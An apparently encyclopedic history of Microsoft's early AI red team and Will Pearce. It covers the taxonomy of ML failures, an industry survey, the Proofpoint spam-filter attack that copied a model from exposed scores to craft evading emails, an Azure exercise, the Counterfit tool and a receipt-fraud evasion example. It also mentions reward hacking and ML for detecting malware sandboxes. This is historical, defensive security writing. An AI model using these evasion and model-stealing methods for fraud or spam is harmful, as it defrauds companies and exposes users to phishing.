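# Will Pearce and Microsoft's early AI red team

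## Why Microsoft began attacking its own machine learning, 2018 to early 2020

Will Pearce is an offensive security specialist who led the red team of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group from about the second half of 2020 until 2022. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do, and Pearce's team attacked systems that contain machine learning. InfoconDB's *Will Pearce*, a speaker biography from those years, lists his duties as attacking AI systems at Microsoft and its partner companies, developing assessment methods, writing tools and doing research. He built Counterfit, an open-source tool for attacking models. He came to Microsoft from the firm Silent Break Security and later joined the AI red team at the chip maker NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *Will Pearce*. Microsoft's program was already about two years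 old when he joined it. The company dates its AI Red Team to 2018 and credits Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, whose job title is "data cowboy", with founding it.

### Red teaming and attacks on models

In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature from July 2024, Ray traces the term "red team" to Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had red teams play the Soviets and blue teams play the United States and its allies. Computer security people borrowed the term a few decades later. Microsoft guidance from August 2023 defines red teaming as emulating real adversaries, with their tools and habits, to find risks and blind spots and to test assumptions.

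Most software does what a programmer wrote, but a machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. This gives attackers openings that ordinary programs lack. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these openings and how to close them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) collected cases from the research literature, and three kinds of attack matter most for Microsoft's early work.

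In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, researchers added noise to an X-ray image, which changed the model's reading from normal to abnormal. In model stealing, the attacker sends many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Researchers recovered a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML this way with 1,150 queries, in under ten minutes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Researchers planted malicious records in a dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, at a rate of 8%, and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

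None of this requires a break-in. The person stealing the BigML model sends the same kind of query as a paying customer, so a security team that watches for intruders may see nothing wrong. The attacker often doesn't need to know the algorithm or the training data, which security people call a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the algorithm or can read the model's code.

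### The team's first years

Siva Kumar described how the team began in *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, an April 2025 column in SC Media. Academics had been warning since 2002 that builders of AI systems neglected security, and researchers had fooled an image recogniser into mistaking a panda for a gibbon. People in industry dismissed this work because they did not think the principle applied to their own products. The new team's mandate was to "use any means necessary to cause AI systems to fail", and so show that the academic attacks were practical.

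The AI red team started as a fairly conventional security team. Siva Kumar recruited cybersecurity experts, as Microsoft did for its other red teams. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the team grew out of red teaming already under way at the company, and that it first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on classical models. Classical models, such as spam filters, sort, score and predict, unlike the later systems that write text. In an interview for CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Siva Kumar recalled that in 2019 he would have described his job as emulating nation states and other persistent, well-resourced attackers. The field was so small that, according to a running joke, all its practitioners would fit in a 14-foot catamaran.

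It is hard to establish how much attacking the team did in these years, because Bullwinkel and colleagues begin their count of operations in 2021. Siva Kumar and his colleagues' writing from 2019 and 2020 is a better guide to what they were trying to do.

### A taxonomy of failures

In November 2019, Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* with three co-authors at Harvard. By their count, researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine learning, too many for practitioners to follow, let alone lawyers and policymakers. The paper lists eleven intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and six unintended ones, in which a system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. One of the six is reward hacking, where a system that learns by trial and error earns its reward in a way its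 designers didn't intend.

Siva Kumar and colleagues had tried an earlier version of their list of machine learning failures on teams across Microsoft and on 23 outside partners. Developers and lawyers kept interpreting the new attacks as familiar ones, such as file theft. In response, Siva Kumar and colleagues marked whether the attacker violates access rights in the traditional sense in each of the eleven intentional failures, and found that in seven the attacker does not.

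Microsoft put all eleven into its existing process for secure software, the Security Development Lifecycle, rather than treating machine learning as a separate problem. The company had reason to trust that process. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) describe how the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server in 2001. In early 2002, the company stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. The lifecycle grew out of that pause, and reported vulnerabilities afterwards fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 editions of Microsoft's database server.

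The taxonomy paper reports two changes at Microsoft. Engineers building machine learning systems now had a threat model to work through before release, listing what could go wrong and who might cause it. Incident responders got a standard way to classify flaws, with a "bug bar" that rates each as critical, important and so on. These are the company's own statements, and the paper gives no figures on how well engineers complied.

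Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote the accompanying guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*. It consists largely of questions for a design review, such as how a team would know if someone had tampered with its training data. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect it and so many models learn from unvetted public data. They also matched each attack to a traditional security parallel. For instance, they rated targeted evasion as critical and compared it to "remote elevation of privilege", in which an outsider gains unauthorized powers over a machine.

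That parallel is a stretch, because a spammer who gets one message past a filter has controlled only one of its outputs, which is much less than controlling a computer. But the label was useful in practice, since a responder who has never heard of evasion still knows how to handle a critical bug.

### Interviews with 28 organisations

For the 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and seven Microsoft colleagues interviewed 28 other organisations about how they were coping. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized. At each, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, although in some places one person did both jobs. Sixteen organisations built their models with standard toolkits, ten rented machine learning as a service, and two built models from scratch.

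All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only 5 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only 6, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about phishing emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks because large companies had released them. Some organisations that rented their models expected the provider to have protected them.

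The interviewers also went through the eleven intentional failures in the 2019 taxonomy and asked which would hurt the organisation most. The table lists the answers alongside the taxonomy's classification of each failure by access.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Violates traditional access rights? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data from which the model learns | No | 10 |
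| Model stealing | Copies the model by querying it | No | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private data behind the model by querying it | No | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Supplies a model with a hidden trigger | Yes | 4 |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a given record was in the training data | No | 3 |
| Evasion | Changes an input to get the wanted answer | No | 2 |
| Reprogramming | Turns the model to a task its makers did not intend | No | 0 |
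| Evasion with physical objects | Fools the model with, say, specially made glasses | No | 0 |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Yes | 0 |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model as a customer downloads it | Yes | 0 |
| Software dependencies | Exploits ordinary bugs in the code around the model | Yes | 0 |

The paper suggests that poisoning came first because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 until users taught it abuse and the company suspended it. A financial technology firm that used models to recommend products mentioned Tay by name. The paper also says that organisations cared most about attacks on privacy, which is harder to reconcile with its own numbers, because model inversion and membership inference together drew seven votes, fewer than poisoning alone. Evasion drew two votes and ordinary software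 flaws drew none, although Microsoft's red team went after these two first.

Each of the 28 respondents could choose only one attack, but the votes total 29. The table of industries also totals 29, with 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields where the text has 22. One organisation may have been counted twice, or a twenty-ninth left out of the text; the paper gives no explanation. The introduction reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their systems, while the results give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. These discrepancies have little effect on the findings. Poisoning received four more votes than model stealing, so one extra vote does not change their order. The share without the right tools is 89% on the first count and 88% on the second, and would be 79% even if all three government bodies had them.

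The choice of organisations is a bigger worry. Siva Kumar and colleagues concede that they left out start-ups, that security-sensitive fields dominate the sample and that most of the organisations operate in the United States or Europe. If anything, this skew should have made the respondents look better prepared than industry as a whole. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold machine learning services.

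Later researchers found a similar lack of awareness. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites Boenisch and colleagues, who found low awareness of security threats among 72 participants, and Mink and colleagues, whose 21 interviews pointed to a lack of exposure to the attacks and the tools. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues also ran their own survey, modeled on the Microsoft study, in which concern about attacks on models was associated with education in security but not with education in machine learning. The survey had only 12 respondents, so this result is at most a hint.

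### What was missing

The rest of the 2020 paper lists what security engineers had for ordinary software but lacked for machine learning. Four of these gaps set much of the agenda for the next few years.

One was a shared catalogue of attacks. Network defenders could look up known techniques in ATT&CK, a public database run by the American non-profit MITRE, and the paper proposed that researchers register attacks on models there too. Microsoft and MITRE released a separate catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, that October.

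Another need was automated testing. Open-source tools such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could already test models, but extending such tests to model stealing, model inversion and membership inference was still a research problem. The authors also wanted the tests to run automatically whenever a developer changed the code, as other security checks did.

They listed red teaming as a gap. They reasoned that the risk of an attack depends on how much damage it would do and how likely it is. Developers can estimate the damage with a threat model, but an independent team has to attempt the attack to judge its likelihood.

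Vulnerability tracking came last. A flaw in ordinary software gets a number in the CVE register and a severity score, so that everyone can refer to the same problem and check whether it affects them. There was no such routine for flaws in models, and nobody knew how to score them. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) found that the eleven failure modes fit better in CWE, a related register that lists general kinds of weakness, such as evasion. A flaw that lets a particular trick defeat one company's filter is closer to what CVE records.

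### Which company was first

In his 2025 column for SC Media, Siva Kumar wrote that Microsoft had started "the industry's first red team focused on AI". Five years earlier, he was lead author of a paper whose passage on red teaming named Facebook as the first to start an AI red team and called the area unexplored for others. All eight authors worked at Microsoft, and they did not mention a team of their own.

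Their evidence for Facebook was thin. They cited *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019), which describes about 5,000 videos, some with swapped faces, for a contest in detecting such fakes. The paper's only connection with red teaming is its byline, "AI Red Team, Facebook AI", which shows that Facebook had a team of that name by October 2019, but not how much earlier the team began.

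Sources also differ on when Microsoft started its red team. The company's own accounts, from 2023 onwards, give 2018. CSO Online puts the launch in 2019, and Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) reports that Microsoft, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google had all set up such teams "since 2019". Some evidence from the time supports the earlier year. In November 2019, Siva Kumar and his co-authors wrote that they had developed the first version of their taxonomy the year before. He was therefore working on attacks against machine learning in 2018, but it is unclear whether he had a red team then or a research project that later became one.

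The 2020 statement deserves more weight than the 2025 one because Siva Kumar and his co-authors made it close to the events and credited a competitor. Microsoft may have had people attacking models in 2018 and only later thought of them as an AI red team, in which case both statements would be honest. The two companies may also have meant different things by the term. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton*, a biography of one of the deepfake paper's authors, describes the Facebook team's subject as weaknesses arising from the use or misuse of AI, in connection with misinformation and election interference. That is very different from stealing a credit-risk model, so people could still disagree about which team was first even if they knew exactly when each was founded.

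## Pearce's attack on a commercial spam filter, 2019 to 2020

Before he joined Microsoft, Pearce was a senior consultant at Silent Break Security, a red team and security consulting firm in Lehi, Utah. On 7 September 2019, he and Nick Landers, the firm's technical lead, gave a 45-minute talk called *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019) at the hacker conference DerbyCon. Its abstract is mostly about how red teams could use machine learning, and mentions attacks on machine learning products only in passing. The talk also covered an attack on a spam filter sold by the email security company Proofpoint. The attack was later the subject of a CVE entry and a case study in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

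Others had already beaten commercial security models. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), formerly the Threat Matrix, includes an example from July 2019, when the firm Skylight Cyber reported that appending a particular string to malicious files got them past Cylance's malware detector. Pearce and Landers instead built a copy of the model they wanted to beat.

### Copying the filter

Proofpoint's filter scored each incoming email and wrote the scores into the header, the technical information that travels with a message but that mail programs usually hide. An outsider who sent an email could read its scores if the customer's mail server returned it with the header attached, for example because the address did not exist.

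Pearce described the method in *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a Microsoft podcast episode from June 2021. He and Landers needed many emails to score, so they used the Enron collection, a public archive of messages from the failed energy company. By his account, they sent every email through the filter and recorded its score, which gave them a set of emails labelled by Proofpoint's own model.

The header contained several scores, so they had to choose one for the copy to predict. According to MITRE, they checked which scores rose and fell together and picked "mlxlogscore" because it tracked the scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, and a higher number meant a safer email.

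They then trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in each email. They represented each email as a "bag of words", which records how often each word appears but not the order. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's predictions are close to the real scores.

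Once they had the copy, Pearce and Landers could test as many words as they liked on their own computer. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported that the attack extracted the filter's training data. This doesn't match Pearce's account, in which the emails came from Enron and only the scores came from Proofpoint. Under Microsoft's taxonomy, the attack was model stealing followed by evasion. Both steps required only the access an ordinary sender has.

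Pearce recalled that the code for the attack was spread across about 15 files and relied on several services. He later built Counterfit partly to put such code in one place.

### An invented example

The following three emails and their scores are invented. They show how someone can learn a filter's preferences from its answers alone.

| Email | Words | Score returned |
|---|---|---|
| A | meeting | 700 |
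| B | prize | 200 |
| C | meeting, prize | 400 |

Suppose the attacker guesses that every email starts from the same score and that each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Emails A and C differ only in the word "prize", and the score drops from 700 to 400, so "prize" costs 300 points. Emails B and C differ only in "meeting", which must be worth 200. Since email A scored 700 with "meeting" in it, the starting score is 500. The copy is therefore:

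score = 500 + 200 × (uses of "meeting") − 300 × (uses of "prize")

This formula reproduces all three answers and also predicts scores for emails the attacker has never sent. An email with "prize" once and "meeting" twice should score 500 + 400 − 300 = 600. A spammer who needs the word "prize" can therefore raise the score from 200 to 600 by adding "meeting" twice.

The prediction could be wrong. If the real filter ignores repeated words, the new email will score 400, the same as email C. The attacker finds out by sending it. The Proofpoint attack involved far more words and a filter that may not have worked by simple addition, so Pearce and Landers trained a network instead of solving equations. Like the formula, the network predicted scores, and they did not need to know how Proofpoint calculated them.

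### The CVE entry

The flaw was listed in the US government's vulnerability database on 30 March 2020. NIST's entry, *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019, the day after the talk. It describes how an attacker could collect scores, build a "copy-cat" model and write emails that score better. NIST classed the underlying weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a category of programming error. This category poorly describes a filter that reveals its scores to outsiders, which illustrates how badly the existing registers suited flaws in models.

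The vulnerability's severity score is 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives a score of 4.3, or medium, on an older version of the scale.

Proofpoint's reply included the calculation behind the 3.7. The company rated the attack as possible over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, but hard to carry out. It counted a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so the rating reflected the leak of the filter's scores but not the possibility that bad emails would get through. Microsoft's 2019 guidance had put targeted evasion, much the same kind of flaw, at the opposite end of the scale, rating it critical.

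### Proofpoint's reply

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but disputed how much this mattered. The score that Pearce and Landers copied was an interim one, which the product did not use directly to block spam. It came from an engine called MLX, and most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Neither MLX nor its scores were used to detect viruses or malware. Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes.

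Pearce and Landers chose the interim score because it correlated with the other scores, so raising it probably helped. But they had observed the correlation in the Enron emails, which nobody had written to fool a filter, and it might not hold for messages designed to raise that score.

The newer engine would also have been much harder to copy this way, because its scores depended on the recipient and the emails were sent to people who did not exist. However, Proofpoint gave no figure for how many customers had the engine, and "the vast majority" implies that some did not.

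The frequent updates are less reassuring. A copy goes out of date when the original changes, but an attacker can collect fresh scores. Adding a new spam rule every five minutes also doesn't mean that the filter changes how it scores the word "unsub" that often.

Proofpoint recommended having the filter reject mail for non-existent recipients before it reached the customer's server, so that no scores came back. Customers could also stop adding the score header, which the company said had no effect on how well the product worked. Neither measure involved retraining the model.

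### What the attack showed

Pearce and Landers showed that outsiders could learn what improved an email's score in a commercial filter, using public data, a simple network and scores that the product exposed. Their work answered people in industry who thought such attacks were only of academic interest. It is less clear how useful the attack would have been to a criminal, because a better score is evidence of evasion but doesn't show that an email was delivered. Neither NIST nor MITRE gives figures for how closely the copy matched the original, how many of the crafted emails reached an inbox, or how many would have done so anyway.

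The attack also depended on the filter's unusually detailed output. It returned a number up to 999 for each email, which reveals much more than a label of "spam" or "not spam". Pearce made the same point in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a talk with Giorgio Severi, a PhD student at Northeastern University. They rank a bare label as a good output for an attacker, a label with a score as better, and scores for every possible label as best. They list Proofpoint's headers among the places to look for such scores. They also call copying a model the most fundamental attack, because the attacker can then prepare everything else offline, and advise using it "all the time".

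Proofpoint's fix was easy, which fits the advice to defenders in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025). The paper argues that most companies should change the system around a model before they try to make the model itself resistant to attack. Training a resistant model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

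Their calculation assumes that a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, and that 1% of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. The model is wrong on 5% of the other 99% of inputs and on every attack, for a total error rate of 5.95%. A resistant replacement therefore has to be at least 94.05% accurate to break even, not counting the cost of training.

This assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that attacks are rare, and neither assumption suits a spam filter. People constantly try to get past it, and a phishing email that gets through can do far more harm than a newsletter in the wrong folder. Even so, few spammers build a copy of the filter first, and hiding the scores makes it harder to build one.

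### Machine learning as the attacker's tool

Another subject of the DerbyCon talk became an academic paper the following year, *Machine Learning for Offensive Security* (2020), which Pearce and Landers wrote with Nancy Fulda, a researcher at Brigham Young University. They tried to recognise sandboxes, the isolated machines on which security products open suspicious files to see what they do. Attackers want to avoid running their software in a sandbox, where defenders will study it.

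The team had used phishing emails to collect lists of the programs running on 384 computers. They labelled each list by hand, judging 324 of the computers to be real workplaces and 60 to be sandboxes. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a small neural network. The team preferred the tree because they could see how it reached its answers.

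The tree's 94.8% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 67 of the 77 computers in its test set were real. A program that always answered "safe" would have scored 87%, only six fewer correct answers than the tree's 73. The tree also missed 3 of the 10 sandboxes, and these are the errors that matter most to an attacker. With so few sandboxes in the test, the tree's true detection rate for them could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

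The comparison between the two models is also questionable, because they were probably not tested on the same cases. The network's exact score, 92.71%, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 77, but it does match 89 out of 96.

Pearce and colleagues called the tree's performance on sandboxes lower than acceptable and the dataset small, and warned that security companies could change their sandboxes overnight. Yet their introduction describes both models as accurate enough to trust with automated decisions about deploying malware, which is hard to reconcile with three misses out of ten. They also noted that a defender could feed their system false information, so their model was open to the sort of trick Pearce and Landers had played on Proofpoint.

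### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the shared catalogue of attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues had called for earlier that year. They borrowed its layout from ATT&CK, which lists attack techniques under tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage. In Microsoft's interviews, security analysts had called attacks on models "futuristic". They already used ATT&CK, and Microsoft wanted them to be able to read the new catalogue without learning a new system.

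To persuade them, the catalogue needed attacks that had worked. Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE argued that analysts who tried to imagine every possible threat would make no progress, and should start from real incidents. But several of the first case studies were weak examples of an attack on a model. At the facial recognition company Clearview AI, an outside researcher had got into a badly configured code repository, which is an ordinary security failure. Researchers at Brown University had rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 largely from published information. Twitter users had corrupted Tay by talking to it. The Proofpoint case was a stronger example because two outsiders had queried a working commercial model, copied it and used the copy to attack the original.

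The attack also illustrated a lesson Microsoft said it had learned from experience, that attackers steal a model as a step towards evading it rather than as an end in itself. A group at Berkeley had done something similar in April 2020, copying commercial translation services and using the copies to find sentences that made Google Translate and Systran produce errors. But Microsoft gave no figures to support the lesson, and the same catalogue includes a copy of GPT-2 that was not made for evasion. If the lesson usually holds, the organisations Microsoft had interviewed were wrong to rank model stealing as a greater concern than evasion.

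The partners disagreed about how urgent the threat was. Microsoft wrote that it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine learning over four years. It cited, without naming, the first CVE for a machine learning component in a commercial system, a description that fits the Proofpoint entry. Charles Clancy of MITRE said in the launch interview that the risks of AI were often overstated and that adversaries rarely tried attacking it first. Pearce's view was closer to Clancy's. In June 2021 he said on Microsoft's podcast that attackers were not really thinking about such attacks and that widespread abuse had yet to be seen.

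Pearce can take half the credit for the Proofpoint attack, one of the best cases in the Threat Matrix, but there is no good reason to credit him with the matrix's design. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's introductory page, lists him among 21 contributors from Microsoft, alongside contributors from 11 other organisations, but does not give their roles. Landers is not listed, although the *Case Studies Page* credits both men with reporting the Proofpoint attack. Pearce said in the 2021 podcast that he had been at Microsoft for about nine months, so he arrived only shortly before the matrix's release.

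## How Pearce's red team worked at Microsoft, 2020 to 2022

Pearce joined Microsoft around September 2020, judging by his June 2021 interview on the company's podcast Security Unlocked. He still led the red team in November 2021, when he and Severi spoke at the Black Hat Europe conference, but a 2022 speaker biography from Swiss Cyber Storm lists him at NVIDIA. He therefore held the post for at least 14 months and at most a little over two years.

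### The people around him

Siva Kumar had pushed for this work inside Microsoft for several years before he persuaded Hyrum Anderson, then chief scientist at the security firm Endgame, to help him lead it. Anderson recounted this in the Security Unlocked episode *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), which aired a week after Pearce's. Anderson ran the team that included both Pearce's red team and the people building defences.

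Siva Kumar explained who did what in Security Unlocked's *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (January 2021). Anderson looked for ways to detect attacks on machine learning, and he and Pearce attacked Microsoft's own systems. Siva Kumar worked with both and took their findings to product teams across the company.

When Anderson arrived, he was the whole red team. In one early operation, he accompanied Azure's conventional red team and told them what a machine learning model would probably look like. Two colleagues found the models, Anderson broke them, and the colleagues completed the operation. By June 2021, Pearce could run an entire operation himself, and Anderson called him "an ops person who gets ML". Pearce was more modest about his abilities. He had no formal training in data science and relied on team members who did for in-depth knowledge of the algorithms.

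It is not entirely clear how this team relates to what Microsoft now calls its AI Red Team. InfoconDB's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* lists the AI Red Team's founder as part of the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning initiative. Microsoft's May 2021 announcement of Counterfit already referred to "our AI red team operations". The simplest reading is that Pearce's team was Microsoft's AI red team at the time and was part of Azure. By 2022, according to Tech Brew, a board of executives from across Microsoft oversaw the AI red team, but no source describes a formal reorganisation.

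### A model as an information asset

Pearce based his view of his job on the idea that a model is a file on a server, which companies connect to websites and other programs as they do with any software. He called it an "information asset" and thought that most existing security practices applied to it. These included giving each person and program only the access it needs (least privilege), keeping an inventory of what the organisation owns, and logging what happens so that someone can spot an attack.

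Pearce thought the people who built models often didn't know any of this. An engineer might put a model on a public site and leave passwords in the code. Many organisations had no list of their models, so their security staff could not check them. Organisations often logged how much people used their models, but not in a form that would help detect an attack. Security people were no better prepared, because they heard "machine learning", thought of maths and lost interest. Pearce admitted he might once have been one of them.

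He wanted to bring the two groups together, and thought security people would find the work familiar. Attacking a model, like attacking other systems, means sending it something, seeing what comes back and trying again. Most of the 28 organisations in Microsoft's study had reported that they lacked the tools to protect their AI. He thought this was "only partly true", because the model was a small part of the system and good tools existed for the rest.

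In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) similarly concluded from a red team operation at Microsoft that access control and permissions still did more than anything else to protect systems that used machine learning.

But access control does little against an attacker who is allowed to use the model, as Pearce knew from his attack on Proofpoint. Logging and returning less information with each answer do help, so his argument still holds to some extent, but it is much stronger for attacks that begin with a break-in.

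Models are also harder to repair. A company can patch an ordinary vulnerability, but Anderson said that what it means to patch a model is "a really gnarly issue". Academics had proposed methods, some of which worked well in some cases.

Pearce did think one problem was new. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on a vast amount of internet text, including personal details that perhaps should never have been public. Language models memorise some of their training data, so people with access to the model may be able to extract those details. Companies know which privacy rules apply to a database of personal data, and Pearce asked whether the same rules applied to a model that had memorised that data. He thought security people would say yes, but many data scientists were "not there yet". Even if they agreed, the rules would be hard to follow, because an administrator can find and delete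 a person's record in a database, but nobody can look through a model's weights in the same way.

### From target to report

Pearce picked some targets because they mattered to Microsoft and picked others for what he called "style points". If the product was already on sale, he could browse the Azure website, set up the service in his team's own account as a customer would, and attack it from there. He then sent the product team a report.

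If the system was unfinished or the stakes were especially high, he approached its developers first. They agreed on rules of engagement and a schedule, and the project again ended with a report on what the red team had done and what it recommended. Buying the product was a good test of what an outsider could do, while working with the developers let the red team find problems before release.

Anderson said that the team asked developers to describe their worst nightmare and then tried to make it happen. This partly addressed Pearce's main complaint about the work, that its impact was hard to show. A red team that makes a model mistake a dog for a cat has to explain why that is bad, while a conventional red team that takes control of a company's network or copies a database of personal data does not. Pearce said that much of the work was finding a demonstration that made the risk obvious without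 resorting to toy examples.

Tech Brew reported in 2022 that a typical red-team project took between six weeks and three months. One person might look for flaws in the open-source software around a model while another tried to steal the model or recover its training data. Microsoft would not say what share of its projects went to the red team.

In one operation, team member Amanda Minnich had to attack a partner's system with only a block of code to work from. She tried to confuse the system with a single image, then with several. She finally gained control of it by replaying a sequence of images in a loop.

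### The exercise against an Azure service

The best public description of an operation from this period is a case study in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In 2020, Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service, in eight steps:

1. The team gathered information about the model behind the service.
2. They entered the network with a valid account.
3. They found the model file and the data they needed from its training.
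4. They copied both out of the network by conventional means.
5. They used the stolen model to create inputs that it would get wrong.
6. They reached the live model through an exposed interface.
7. They submitted their inputs to check that these worked on the real system.
8. They replayed the inputs and achieved their goal.

Steps 2 to 4 were conventional hacking, and they made the rest much easier. The team had the real model, so they didn't need to build a copy of it, which Pearce and Landers had needed to do with Proofpoint. They could also prepare the attack offline, where the service's operators couldn't notice failed attempts. Stricter permissions on the model file might have stopped them at step 3 without any change to the model, as Pearce and Anderson's argument implies. MITRE doesn't identify the service or explain what its model did, so we can't judge how serious the disruption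 would have been for customers.

There is no good reason to credit Pearce with this operation. MITRE names nobody, and it added the case to its catalogue on 23 October 2020, weeks after he arrived. The case resembles the operation in which Anderson accompanied the Azure red team. Microsoft had made parts of that operation public, but Anderson did not say that it was the one in MITRE's catalogue.

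A second case certainly predates Pearce. In February 2020, Azure's red team attacked a new product for running AI on devices outside the data centre. They obtained a public version of the underlying model and studied its answers. Then they built an automated system that kept altering an image, in ways a person would not notice, until the model misclassified it. Microsoft was automating such attacks before Pearce built Counterfit.

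### Counterfit

At first, Pearce wrote a new script for each attack, which took too long because he had so many models to test. Researchers had already published code for many attacks in libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack. But using a library meant writing code, and Pearce was used to hacking tools that he could run by typing commands. Many of the libraries also handled only one or two kinds of data. Microsoft had models for text, images, audio and more, and Pearce said he "didn't wanna use five different tools".

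Pearce built Counterfit for his own use, and Microsoft released it to the public in May 2021. The name is a pun on model stealing. Data scientists "fit" a model to data, so to "counterfit" a model is to steal it.

Counterfit separates three jobs that Pearce's scripts had mixed together. The target is code for sending inputs to a particular model and reading its answers. The attack is an algorithm, usually from one of the libraries, that selects the next input. The log records every input and answer. Once someone has written a target, they can try many attacks on the model without knowing how it works or rewriting the attacks. The model can be in any company's cloud or on the user's own machine.

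Microsoft proposed three uses:

- **Red teaming.** Attackers could use the tool in an operation alongside their existing software. Microsoft deliberately made it resemble Metasploit, a popular program for breaking into networks.
- **Scanning.** A company could run a standard set of attacks on its models, fix what it found and scan again to measure progress. Microsoft was scanning its own live services and trying the same thing on models in development.
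- **Logging.** The records from an attack would show defenders what one looks like, and they could use them to build a detector.

Scanning a model is less conclusive than scanning a network for known flaws. If an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the user may have chosen poor settings. Pearce and Severi call an evasion attack's settings "make-or-break", so one clean scan is weak evidence that a model is robust.

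The first version also did less than Microsoft had announced. The announcement said that users could evade and steal models, but in December 2021 Microsoft described the first release as offering evasion attacks and listed stealing among the features of a new version. The new version could also try to recover training data, and it included attacks that exploit knowledge of a model's internals.

Pearce had not expected Counterfit to be so popular, and thought it would soon need a developer to maintain it. Microsoft said that organisations of all sizes had "heavily downloaded" the tool, but gave no figures. The OECD's catalogue entry for it shows that 942 people have starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it. Nobody has submitted an example of its use to the catalogue.

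### A $20 receipt that reads $30

Pearce's most concrete example of the team's work was expense fraud. An employee spends $20, alters the receipt so that the company's software reads $30, and makes $10. Many such systems send the receipt to a person if the model is less than 90% confident in its reading, so the attacker needs the model to misread the receipt with at least 90% confidence.

Counterfit's attacks search for such an input by trial and error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 98% chance that the receipt says $20 and a 1% chance that it says $30. The algorithm alters a small patch of the image and queries the model again. If the chance of $30 rises to 3%, it keeps the change; if the chance falls, it undoes the change and tries another. After many queries, the model may give $30 a 70% chance. The model would then misread the receipt, but the receipt would still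 go to a person, so the algorithm continues until the chance passes 90%.

This method, which resembles one called Square Attack, needs the model's scores. Another algorithm on Pearce and Severi's list, HopSkipJump, needs only the final answer. It can start with an image that the model already reads as $30 and gradually make it look more like the real receipt, while keeping the model's answer at $30.

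Neither method is guaranteed to work. Pearce and Severi warn that saving an altered image as a JPG can ruin the attack, because the compression changes the pixels again. An attacker who practised on the company's live system would also send many doctored receipts to its reviewers, so practising on a copy of the model would be wiser.

The 90% rule is a sensible way to catch accidental errors, but it offers little protection against someone trying to make the model confidently wrong. Checking the claim against the employee's card statement would work better and wouldn't require changing the model. A fraudster could also avoid the attack altogether and use a much simpler method, opening the receipt in a photo editor and turning the 2 into a 3, which might fool the reviewer as well.

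### Arming the other side

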